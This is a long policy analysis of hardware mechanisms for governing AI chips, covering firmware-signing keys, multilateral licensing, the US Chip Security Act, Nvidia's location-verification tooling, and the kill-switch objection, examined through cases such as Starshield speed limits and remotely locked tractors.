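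Newer training methods exchange updates much less often. If pods synchronise only once every few hundred steps, a 20-second delay hardly matters. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that an owner could bridge pods by tampering with a few devices rather than every chip. They expect distributed training to weaken limits on linking chips far more than it weakens licences or location checks.

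A fixed set is also hard to maintain, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and replacements have to join the pod. If the manufacturer must authorise each replacement, it holds a key again, although refusing a spare part is a much weaker power than switching off the whole pod. O'Gara and colleagues' alternative, an adjustable cap on the number of linked chips, is more flexible but fully restores the key-holder's role, since a regulator or another trusted party must authorise each change.

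A lifetime limit on each chip's total operations would need no key-holder either, but it would be a poor way to prevent large training runs. Keeping 100,000 H100s below a combined 10^26 operations would require a limit of 10^21 per chip. Each chip would reach that limit in about 12 days at peak speed, and would then be unusable even for harmless work.

Fixed limits suit the narrow purpose of selling chips for running models or modest training while making them harder to combine into a frontier-scale cluster. They cannot disable a stolen chip, tell a permitted user from a forbidden one or respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when the chip was made. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly assigns fixed sets to preventing unauthorised training and offline licensing to enforcing rules about who may use a chip and where. Buyers who fear a foreign off-switch benefit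 from knowing a fixed set's restrictions when they buy, provided that the chip's firmware cannot add new ones.

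## The separate powers that make up control of a chip

Firmware that can add restrictions to a fixed set can also change the rules of most other governance mechanisms. One party may write the rule, another sign the licences and a third sign the firmware. *Resourced Authority* treats the holder of the licence-signing key as the governing authority, but that is true only if nobody else can change the code that checks the licence.

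### Seven powers

The power to design and manufacture the chip comes before all the others. The designer chooses which public keys go into the fuses and which functions firmware can change. The designer or the factory could also secretly add a function that is not in the published design. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, know of no way to inspect a finished leading-edge chip, with tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, without destroying it. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so taking apart a sample cannot show that the remaining chips are unaltered. Sampling still helps if a cheater would have to alter many chips.

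The holder of the firmware-signing key can add an off-switch to a chip that was sold without one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using firmware updates to make chips report their location and require periodic authorisation.

The power to write the ruleset could belong to a company instead of a government. O'Gara and colleagues point out that companies could use these mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a ruleset would generally be the same for everyone, so its author could not easily single out one owner.

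Whoever issues a chip's licences can stop it from being used by withholding them. Harack and colleagues consider who should run the licensing system. If a state runs it for its own chips while others watch, the state can leave the agreement and keep using them. If the other side runs it, the state may lose the use of its chips when it leaves, which makes its commitment more credible but also makes it more dependent on the other side. The parties can also run the system jointly and sign licences together.

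Someone must also establish the facts a rule applies to, such as where a chip is or how many operations it has performed. If a chip runs only after a landmark server confirms its location, the server's operator can stop the chip by not answering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that anonymous requests might not prevent this, because the operator could ignore them too. Measurements from inside the chip depend on its firmware. Ansari notes that firmware interfaces can reach current chips' performance counters, which were designed for debugging.

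The power to inspect or open a chip belongs first to its owner, who has physical possession. Foreign inspectors need the host country's permission.

Finally, a government may be able to compel any of these holders by law. This can put powers that separate companies hold under a single government's control.

The table compares Nvidia's current chips with two kinds of proposal. The national licensing column follows the plans by Petrie and CNAS. The last column describes a multilateral version of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In that design, an extra processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, with both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure.

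| Power | Nvidia's chips today | National licensing | Multilateral flexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacture | Nvidia designs, mainly TSMC manufactures | The same firms | The same firms for the AI chip; an open design and monitored production for the added unit |
| Sign firmware | Nvidia | The vendor | Several states together, for the added unit |
| Write the ruleset | Nvidia, within the law | A national government or regulator | The states in the agreement |
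| Establish the facts | Nvidia's attestation and location services; inspectors | The regulator, the vendor or a contractor | The added unit, with landmarks run by several states |
| Issue licences | Nobody, though new firmware could create the role | A regulator, or in CNAS's plan possibly the manufacturer | Any one, a majority or all of a set of governments |
| Inspect or open the chip | The owner; officials whom the host country admits | The owner; officials whom the host country admits | The owner; experts from the member states, who also take samples apart |
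| Compel a holder by law | The US government for Nvidia; the host country for the owner | The vendor's and regulator's governments; the host country for the owner | Each government for the firms and key-holders under its jurisdiction |

The last column is largely hypothetical. Ansari rates multiparty control of training runs as speculative, finds no prototype, and lists basic open questions, such as what happens when one signatory does not respond.

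### Five states and one vendor

Suppose five states, A to E, agree to limit the size of training runs. Every AI chip needs a new licence each month, signed by at least three of the five states. The vendor is in state A and alone holds the firmware-signing key. A's government can order the vendor to use that key and to keep the order secret. The chips run firmware version 6, which contains the rule, the code that checks licences and the group's public key.

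Suppose A, which formally needs two partners to do anything, wants to exempt its own data centres from licensing. It orders the vendor to write version 7 of the firmware, which is identical to version 6 except that the licence check always succeeds. The vendor signs it and A's operators install it. When a chip next starts up, it finds a valid vendor signature and a higher version number than before, so it runs the new firmware. From then on the chip needs no licence, but A still applies for licences every month so that nobody notices.

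Attestation might not expose this. A genuine report from the chip would show that version 7 has a different hash from version 6. But if the vendor certifies the chips' identity keys, as Nvidia does today, A can order it to certify a key that belongs to no chip. A could then use that key to sign false reports that its chips are running version 6.

An honest vendor would also struggle to prove that it had not misused its signing key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the engineering volume of the flexHEG series, notes that a signature proves that the key's holder approved an update, but proving that the holder never approved one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the secret key.

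Now suppose A wants to be able to stop B's chips. It orders version 8, which fixes a real security flaw but also replaces the group's public key with A's own. B's operators install it because they need the fix. Their chips now accept only licences that A has signed, so A can stop the chips by refusing to renew their licences. Rollback protection prevents B's operators from returning to version 6.

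Requiring all five states to sign licences would not help, because A can remove or rewrite the rule through its control over the vendor, without using the shared key. Control is therefore shared only in name, though the arrangement still restricts the other four states. B, for example, cannot exempt itself without two partners.

A might be caught, for example if an engineer talked or if B's experts examined version 8 before installing it. If A were caught after installation, the other states would have grounds to retaliate, but A's key would still control their chips.

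### Requiring the states to approve updates

The most direct remedy is for the chip to require the states' signatures on new firmware as well as the vendor's. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a procedure for multi-party approval, in which the chip hashes the update, counts the valid signatures from different authorised parties and accepts the update once it has enough. A change to one setting within an agreed range could need fewer signatures than a completely new system. Versions 7 and 8 would fail unless A could persuade or deceive enough of the other states.

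The vendor alone must not be able to replace the code that counts the signatures. The states also have to read each update carefully before approving it, because a single update can change who approves later ones, which could give A permanent control.

This protection slows repairs, because several governments have to examine every security fix while the chips remain vulnerable. If enough states refuse to sign, they can hold back a fix that everyone needs until they win some other concession. The protection also doesn't stop A from ordering the vendor to hide a second accepted key in the wiring of the next generation of chips.

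*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers the danger that a chip's designer will abuse its usual authority to sign updates, and suggests that a secure way to revoke keys appears necessary. Revoking the vendor's key would protect B's chips if the revocation notice reached them before version 8 did. It would have little effect on A's own chips, because A's operators have no reason to deliver the notice.

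### Fixing the rule at manufacture

The rule, the group's public key and the licence check could instead be built into the chip's wiring, as in Petrie's embedded off-switches. Version 7 would then be useless, but A might still stop B's chips with firmware that blocked their licences from reaching the check.

Updates cannot repair a flaw in a hard-wired check, so anyone who finds the flaw can exploit it until the chips wear out or their owners replace them.

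A fixed rule also becomes outdated. According to a figure Ansari cites, the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a cap set at the frontier when a chip left the factory would be about a thousandth of the frontier five years later, which could make it too strict for ordinary work. More efficient training methods would meanwhile let developers build more capable systems without exceeding the cap, so it could also become too lax for dangerous work.

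A compromise is to make only part of the ruleset permanent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a "baseline ruleset" that would always allow some harmless uses, and compares it to a bill of rights. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that no one could patch a flaw in the baseline without the users' cooperation.

Permanent limits on future rules, such as a ban on adding a kill switch, would protect owners more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers this most likely infeasible, at least in early versions, because designers would have to define a "kill switch" or "backdoor" precisely enough for unchangeable firmware to detect one, and get that firmware right the first time.

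### Letting owners refuse updates

If owners can refuse updates, B's operators can protect B from a remote shutdown by keeping version 6 and never installing version 8. But A's operators can still exempt A by installing version 7.

Owners could also keep firmware with a known security flaw, or refuse a stricter rule that all five states had approved. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes voluntary updates as enough if chips only have to attest to how they are used, because the attestation shows which rules apply. Voluntary updates are not enough if every chip has to enforce the latest rules.

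The proposed solution is for each licence to specify a minimum firmware version. With three-month licences, an owner could postpone an update for up to three months before the chip stopped, which largely cancels the right to refuse. It could also make the five-state arrangement worse. If the states raised the minimum to version 8 for its security fix, their shared licences would force B to install A's key.

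### A test for shared control

The five-state case suggests that control is shared only if every power sufficient to override the others is shared. An analyst can test any proposal by choosing an outcome, such as a chip running without the group's consent, listing all the ways to bring it about, and finding the smallest number of independent parties who could carry out each one. The lowest of these numbers shows how widely control is shared. In the five-state case, it takes three states to issue a licence but only one government to order new firmware, so the lowest number is one.

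The number of parties needed to stop a chip against the group's will can differ from the number needed to license one, so the two need separate counts. With a hard-wired rule, A needs two partners to license its own chips, but it may be able to stop B's chips through the vendor alone. A proposal can therefore prevent secret exemptions and still leave one government able to shut down another's chips.

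The key-holders also have to be independent. If one government can compel three of the five, it can produce a valid licence by itself, even if the three work for different companies.

Some powers are safer if nobody has them, such as the power to disable a chip remotely. A flexHEG would erase its secrets if someone broke into the enclosure, and could also disable the chip permanently. This mechanism would be separate from the processor that receives updates, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Other powers do not need to be shared because they cannot override anything. For example, an inspector who can only examine a chip cannot rewrite its rules.

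The test is very hard to pass if applied strictly, because a hidden function in the silicon could defeat every other safeguard and only a few firms design and make advanced chips. Harack and colleagues expect these firms and their governments to resist joint checks on production unless they can protect trade secrets. However, a hidden circuit must be in place before a chip leaves the factory, while the holder of the firmware-signing key can change the chip's rules at any time afterwards. For chips already in use, sharing the power to sign firmware is therefore more urgent than splitting the licence key.

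## Control by one government and one vendor: the United States and Nvidia

Nvidia alone holds the key that signs firmware for its chips, and it is subject to US law. Since 2025 the company and Congress have also been setting up ways to check where exported chips are. Congress has been working on the Chip Security Act, which would make such checks a condition of export, and Nvidia is making its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some foreign customers. Neither the Act nor the tool is designed to switch a chip off, but one of the Act's sponsors wants a further law under which advanced chips would need a licence to run.

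### How many chips reach China

Supporters justify these checks by pointing to smuggling. By one estimate, smugglers and their intermediaries diverted more than 450,000 AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If all the chips matched the H100, they could together perform 10^26 operations, the old US reporting threshold, in under three days at peak speed. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, though, and published guesses vary widely. In 2025, CNAS put the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

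Court cases are firmer evidence that smuggling happens, but they don't reliably show its scale. Besides the Malaysian shell company and the replica servers described earlier, Reuters reported in 2025 that prosecutors in Singapore had charged three people with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Reuters also cited the analyst firm SemiAnalysis as saying that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its AI systems with Nvidia chips banned from sale to China.

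Nvidia cannot supply the missing total. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, testified to two House committees on 2 December 2026. When asked whether Nvidia knew the location of every export-controlled GPU it had sold, he answered "Every one? No", according to the transcript quoted by Bardella (2026) in *THE AGENDA*.

Even the low estimates are a good reason for some kind of location check, since neither the seller nor the government knows where the chips are. They are a much weaker reason for an off-switch, because an agency might well want to disable a smuggled cluster but would have to find it first.

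### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Senate version of the Act in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the House version a week later, with Bill Foster, a Democrat, as co-leader. Foster is a former physicist who has designed chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026.

The committee's text leaves most decisions to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes BIS. The Secretary must require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit. The first round of rules can require only techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law.

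This leaves the Secretary a very wide choice. Newsroom America reports that the strictest option would have each GPU signal its location when it comes online, while another would accept a company's own declaration. One official's decision could determine whether the Act creates a worldwide network of timed checks or only requires companies to file forms.

The committee also gave Commerce more time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two versions clause by clause. Rehman supports the bill and claims no legal expertise, but quotes the main provisions in full.

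| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Commerce requires reports of possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce completes an assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Must | May, within two years of finishing the assessment |

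If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as about December 2030. Rehman wants supporters to press Commerce to move much faster.

The reporting rule applies whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, so even a chip that has only stopped responding must be reported to BIS. The text allows "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism first. If that time is too short, BIS will spend much of its effort on broken hardware, but if it is too long, smugglers will have weeks to move the chips.

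Under another provision, Commerce may keep a register of where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman thinks Commerce should be required to keep one, partly because the records could later help to verify a treaty. They would help the United States to verify one, but a rival state has less reason to trust records that Washington compiled.

### Kill switches and the later assessment

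The committee's text states that the Act does not require a kill switch or geofencing. This contradicts the claim that Congress is ordering a kill switch, but it gives owners little protection because a chipmaker could still add one voluntarily or under another law.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the draft bill it examines as prohibiting any feature that could weaken cybersecurity or "disable functionality without due process". A prohibition would protect an owner much better than a statement about what the Act does not require. Its protection abroad would still be limited, since US officials and courts would presumably decide what counted as due process for a data centre in, say, Malaysia.

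CSIS also notes that the draft postpones more invasive measures, including performance throttling and telemetry (automatic reports on how a machine is running), until after a feasibility study. RAND's licensing proposal would throttle chips whose licences have expired. Commerce could therefore use the study to move by regulation from location checks to usage licences, though lawyers would need to judge whether the final wording permits this. Because the study would come first, opponents would have a chance to object before any such rule exists.

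Stronger mechanisms would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The rule would not cover a chip already installed abroad as long as it stayed with the same owner, unless Nvidia extended the mechanism to it through a firmware update.

### Objections from industry, and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Supporters had said since May 2025 that the technology already existed. Reuters, citing two sources, reported that Google tracks its own AI chips across its data centres for security.

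Google's system is a limited precedent because nobody at Google has a smuggler's incentive to defeat the check. The demonstration on Nvidia's H100 is more relevant, but it was also far from a test against a determined owner.

Foster says that Nvidia is privately less doubtful than its trade association. In an interview published on 12 November 2026, he told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had worked through the technical questions with him and reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", Newsroom America reports. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request to confirm it, so the account of this private conversation is Foster's alone. Still, less than three weeks after the interview was published, Nvidia announced that it would require location checks from a whole class of customers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that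 such checks are infeasible. Their resistance to cheating remains untested.

The industry worries that foreign customers will avoid a chip that reports to Washington. Huizenga shares the concern for US technological leadership but argued, in a statement quoted by Reuters, that the United States needs such safeguards to keep its advantage, because without them the chips fall into the wrong hands. Both effects could be real. A country with no interest in smuggling might accept a coarse location check to get the best available chips, but refuse the same chips if they came with a licence that Washington could withhold.

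Rehman, by contrast, objects that the text allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by making short-notice visits alongside scheduled ones. Commerce could fix the problem in its regulations.

### Into the defence bill

The Act's best chance of becoming law has been the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets US military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), so legislators often attach other measures to it. By July 2026, the Chip Security Act and two other measures aimed at China were being added to the bill for fiscal 2027. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026,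 *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Negotiations were still going on at the start of December. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last that the measures needed. A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could have voted as early as that week. The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

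The same text would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. A remote-access licence is legal permission for a company to rent out computing power, and the chip does not check it. But the licence covers the renting of chips abroad, which no location check can detect.

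Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes a struggle between Congress and the president over who controls export policy. US policy has shifted repeatedly. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, but that summer it agreed to let them resume. Teter testified that the administration expected 15% of the revenue and that Nvidia, which considered such fees illegal, paid nothing. By December 2026 the administration was allowing exports of the more powerful H200 case by case, while Congress prepared to ban exports of the next generation. These shifts are reason enough for a foreign buyer to worry about depending on Washington, even if the buyer doesn't suspect it of malice.

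### China's summons and Nvidia's denial

The Chip Security Act had consequences in China long before any vote on it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoor risks in the H20 and hand over supporting documents. In its notice, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed US experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. The notice included no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

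Nvidia replied within a week. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs do not and should not have such features, and compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He argued that hackers and hostile states could also exploit a built-in switch, and that the Clipper chip had shown this in the 1990s.

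Reber's statement also rejected a comparison that the bill's supporters often make, to a phone that its owner can locate or wipe after a theft. Reber argued that the phone is different because its software is optional and its user controls it. Nvidia did not object to monitoring that customers knew about and consented to.

Nvidia's denial may be entirely true and still leave a Chinese buyer exposed. It covers the chips as sold, but Nvidia could later change how they work by signing new firmware. The company could keep its promise for years and then have to break it under a US order. Neither a statement by Nvidia nor a Chinese inspection of the chips in their current state could rule this out.

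Sales did not recover. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in August 2025, and Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April. That autumn, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's advanced chip market had gone from 95% to zero.

Nvidia's missing orders from China had causes besides the backdoor scare. The United States had interrupted the sales in April, China wants its own chip industry to grow, and Nvidia's finance chief cited both geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition when explaining the missing orders. But the suspicion gave Beijing a security reason for a policy that also served its industry. A bill still far from passage was enough to provide that reason, which suggests that a mandatory mechanism could hurt exports too.

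### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as optional software for customers with many GPUs. A program that the customer installs on its servers sends data about the GPUs' use, condition and errors to a service that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia described the data as read-only, meaning the tool could not change how a chip ran. Newsroom America reports that the tool could show which country a chip was in, and that Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but did not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

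On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its location-verification tool. Nvidia says the tool "enables customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". It works out location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

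Three parties can therefore see at least some of the records: the customer, which has its own data; Nvidia, which hosts the service; and BIS, which gets what it needs for its audits. A neocloud in Malaysia that has to install an American company's software for an American agency's audit is hardly acting independently, even though Nvidia describes the customer as the one doing the verifying. Nvidia's description of the tool includes no role for the Malaysian government.

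The change also weakens Reber's distinction. In 2025 Reber defended software that users could choose and control, but neoclouds abroad no longer have that choice. Fleet Intelligence is still neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, since Nvidia has announced it openly and it only reports data. Bloomberg considers the announcement a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026).

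Nvidia says that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is less than a quarter of the estimated number diverted to China in two years. Most of these GPUs belong to customers who chose to install the tool, which a smuggler would not do. Requiring neoclouds to install it extends coverage to a riskier group, and Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects this to affect Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore in particular. But the requirement would not cover a shell company that buys servers for a private data centre and does not rent them out, because such a company is not a neocloud.

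Fleet Intelligence runs as software on the owner's servers, so an owner can presumably remove it, though the servers would then stop reporting. Nvidia's power to enforce the requirement therefore comes mostly from its control over future supply, as it does in the company's partner programme in Southeast Asia.

Nvidia is also moving closer to the US government. It has created a national security team of people with government experience, which will work with the intelligence community, and it supports legislation to give the new remote-access rules a firmer legal basis. These steps are a reasonable way to catch smugglers, but a foreign state would also have good grounds to treat Nvidia and the US government as a single party rather than two independent ones.

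### Foster's licence to operate

Foster wants to go beyond location checks. In 2025, Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling* reported that his early plans were to verify where chips were and to stop them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act made location verification a requirement but called only for a study of stronger measures. According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect.

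The politics have become more favourable to him. Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and incoming committee chairs have promised investigations that include Nvidia and chips. A licensing bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Industry would probably also resist the bill more strongly than it did the Chip Security Act, because the bill would require the kind of control that Reber called unacceptable.

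Whether the law reaches private clusters depends on what "connect" means. If the licence is checked only when a chip joins a network or a cloud service, the owner of a private cluster could avoid the check by staying offline. To prevent this, the law would have to require an expiring licence that the chip itself enforces, as in Petrie's designs, and that would take longer to develop.

In a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster suggested that the issuer might be "some entity controlled by the trusted democracies of the world", which owners would periodically have to contact for time-limited licences. Such a body would depend less on a single election than the US Commerce Department does. China would be excluded by design, and many of the countries that now buy Nvidia's chips might be excluded too. For them, the licences would still be under foreign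 control, but by several governments instead of one.

Even for its members, the body would have less control than its name suggests as long as the licence check was in Nvidia's firmware. The US government could order Nvidia to sign an update that rejected the body's licences, as in the five-state case. Chips already in use could not enforce Foster's licences until Nvidia signed new firmware for them.

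## The kill-switch objection, premise by premise

Foster's licence would let its issuer stop a data centre in Malaysia by declining to renew a small file. Critics call this a kill switch, meaning remote disablement that its holder can use at will against the chip's owner. The objection usually appears as a slogan, but there is a proper argument behind it:

1. Remote disablement lets its holder stop computing in another country or company.
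2. The holder, its successor or someone who can compel it would at some point use this power for ends outside the agreement that justified it.
3. The target could not detect or counter this in time.
4. The holder's existing leverage does not already give it the same power.

So no state or firm should depend on chips that have the function.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the harm from a misused switch would outweigh what the buyer gains from the chips.

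### Stopping a computer abroad

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that such a switch might not work. Hardware off-switches still have no working prototypes, and Ansari argues that time to build them is running out, because a handful of firms may no longer dominate chipmaking by the time chips with off-switches are widespread. A government that objected to the switch might buy its chips elsewhere or learn to disable the switch in a laboratory.

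But Nvidia already has part of this power. Although it denies that its GPUs contain a kill switch, its firmware-signing key could authorise one. Doubt about whether a switch would work against a foreign state is also a problem for its supporters, because a switch that couldn't stop that state's chips couldn't be used to enforce a treaty against it.

Stolen farm machinery shows that a remote lock can work over a long distance, even when an adversary holds the equipment. In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some went as far as Chechnya, more than 1,100 km away, where the thieves found that the machines had been locked remotely. CNN relied mainly on an unnamed source, who also said the thieves were looking for a way around the lock.

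The case is weak evidence of misuse, because the buyer of a tractor would want it to stop working for a thief. But the writer Cory Doctorow argued in *About Those Kill-Switched Ukrainian Tractors* (2022) that the same kind of command would work against any farmer.

### Misuse by the holder, a successor or a government

The best reason to doubt premise 2 is that misuse would hurt the holder, because a supplier that switched off one customer for political reasons would frighten the rest. But the premise requires only that somebody who controls the key during the chips' life, or who can give orders to whoever controls it, wants badly enough to use it. Those people may change, since any chip that lasts five years will be running during at least one US presidential election.

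The dispute over the International Criminal Court is about whether a government can compel a company to cut off a customer. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against the court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and US companies could no longer freely serve its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that a sanctioned official had lost access after discussions between the company and the court, but denied ever suspending services to the court as a whole. Microsoft did not make clear who had decided to disconnect the account.

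Even on Microsoft's account, a foreign official lost an American service because of a US sanctions order whose purpose had nothing to do with email. The order did not shut down the institution, contrary to some retellings. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft had promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. That promise has some value to customers, but Microsoft could lose such a case.

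Ukraine's dispute over Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, is closer to the case that critics of chip controls have in mind. Ukrainian forces use Starshield to guide drones. On 14 October 2026, their terminals began losing connection above about 160 km/h, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*. *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the limit lasted ten days and that nobody in Washington would say who had ordered it.

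Several people have since offered incompatible accounts:

- Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the Pentagon's leaders had received a message from inside the White House that the service needed to be slowed. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) also quotes a senior US official's denial that the president had made any such request. The White House did not answer when Reuters asked whether someone else there had.
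- Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that the US military or the president decides on any limits.
- The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave the order, though its sources disagreed about how this came about, according to Altman (2026), in *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*.
- The Pentagon said it had given no order and did not investigate, and Trump professed not to know who had, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *SpaceX объяснила замедление Starshield техническими проблемами* (2026).

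The timing suggests a motive, because Washington had been pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Trump blamed those attacks for high energy prices before the midterm elections. Together with the three officials' account, this makes the October limit fairly strong evidence for premise 2. It is not conclusive, partly because the terms of Ukraine's access are not public and outsiders cannot check whether they allowed such a limit. A safety agreement on chips would presumably list the permitted grounds for a shutdown, which would at least make a breach easier to identify.

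The affair also shows that misuse provokes a backlash. Tucker (2026), in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say*, quotes one US ally's complaint: "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it." But the backlash comes after the damage and mostly hurts an industry, while an official who gives such an order may care more about the next election. In November Ukraine reported the same limit again, less than three weeks after the first had ended. If the second limit was deliberate, the backlash had not deterred whoever imposed it.

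### Noticing and responding in time

A data centre that stops working is hard to overlook, and its owner physically holds the chips. Both facts count against premise 3. In Ukraine's case, President Zelensky was saying by 12 November that his forces had investigated and found systematic restrictions at 161 km/h (100 mph) along the whole front line and in occupied areas. A Ukrainian official said that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). Altman could not independently verify the Ukrainian claims, although an American analyst had heard the same from a front-line unit.

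The cause was much harder to find. SpaceX told Altman that the allegation was false and that "There has been no change". A few days later, Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington said SpaceX had described the limit to Kyiv as a technical issue. Both statements could be true if a fault, rather than a decision, restored the October setting. RBC-Ukraine reports that after five days Kyiv still had no further explanation.

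A victim that cannot show who acted, or whether anyone did, will struggle to retaliate or win over allies. An expiring chip licence would leave the same doubt. The Starshield limit was easy to detect because connections failed at one exact speed. But if a chip ran 3% slower, or slowed down only when linked to thousands of others, users might blame ageing hardware or a congested network.

Countering a limit takes even longer. Ukraine is developing its own satellite communications, but Altman notes that even Ukrainian officials do not expect them to come close to replacing SpaceX's. By December, militaries were looking for alternatives, and Ukraine's NATO allies wanted their own systems, according to *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026). The International Criminal Court had an easier task because it needed only different office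 software, but the German newspaper Handelsblatt did not report until October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's.

Whether a response comes "in time" depends on what the computers are for. A company training a model can lose two weeks and resume from its last saved copy, but an air-defence network can't wait that long. Zelensky said Russian strikes had already got through because Ukraine's interceptors were too slow to stop jet-powered drones. Premise 3 is therefore strong for military and emergency systems but fairly weak for most commercial work.

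### Leverage that already exists

The usual answer to premise 4 is that countries that buy American chips have already accepted a dependence on American goodwill, and a kill switch would add little to it. Washington can stop new sales, as it did with the H20. Nvidia can withhold firmware updates, and cloud companies can close accounts.

The debate over the F-35 fighter supports this answer. In March 2025, after Washington paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, Europeans asked whether the United States could disable the aircraft it had sold them. A representative of the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch was more than a rumour. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office replied that none existed, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise. Few people dispute that most operators need American software updates, spare parts and mission data, the files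 that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. An air force that lost them could keep flying for a while, but with fewer working aircraft and older information about threats.

The phrase "for a while" is the weak point in the comparison, because existing levers mostly work slowly, which gives the target time to negotiate, stockpile or find another supplier.

| What the holder withholds | How soon it hurts | What the target can do meanwhile |
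|---|---|---|
| New chips | Months to years | Keep using the chips it has; buy or smuggle others |
| Firmware updates | When a serious flaw appears | Keep running, with more security risk |
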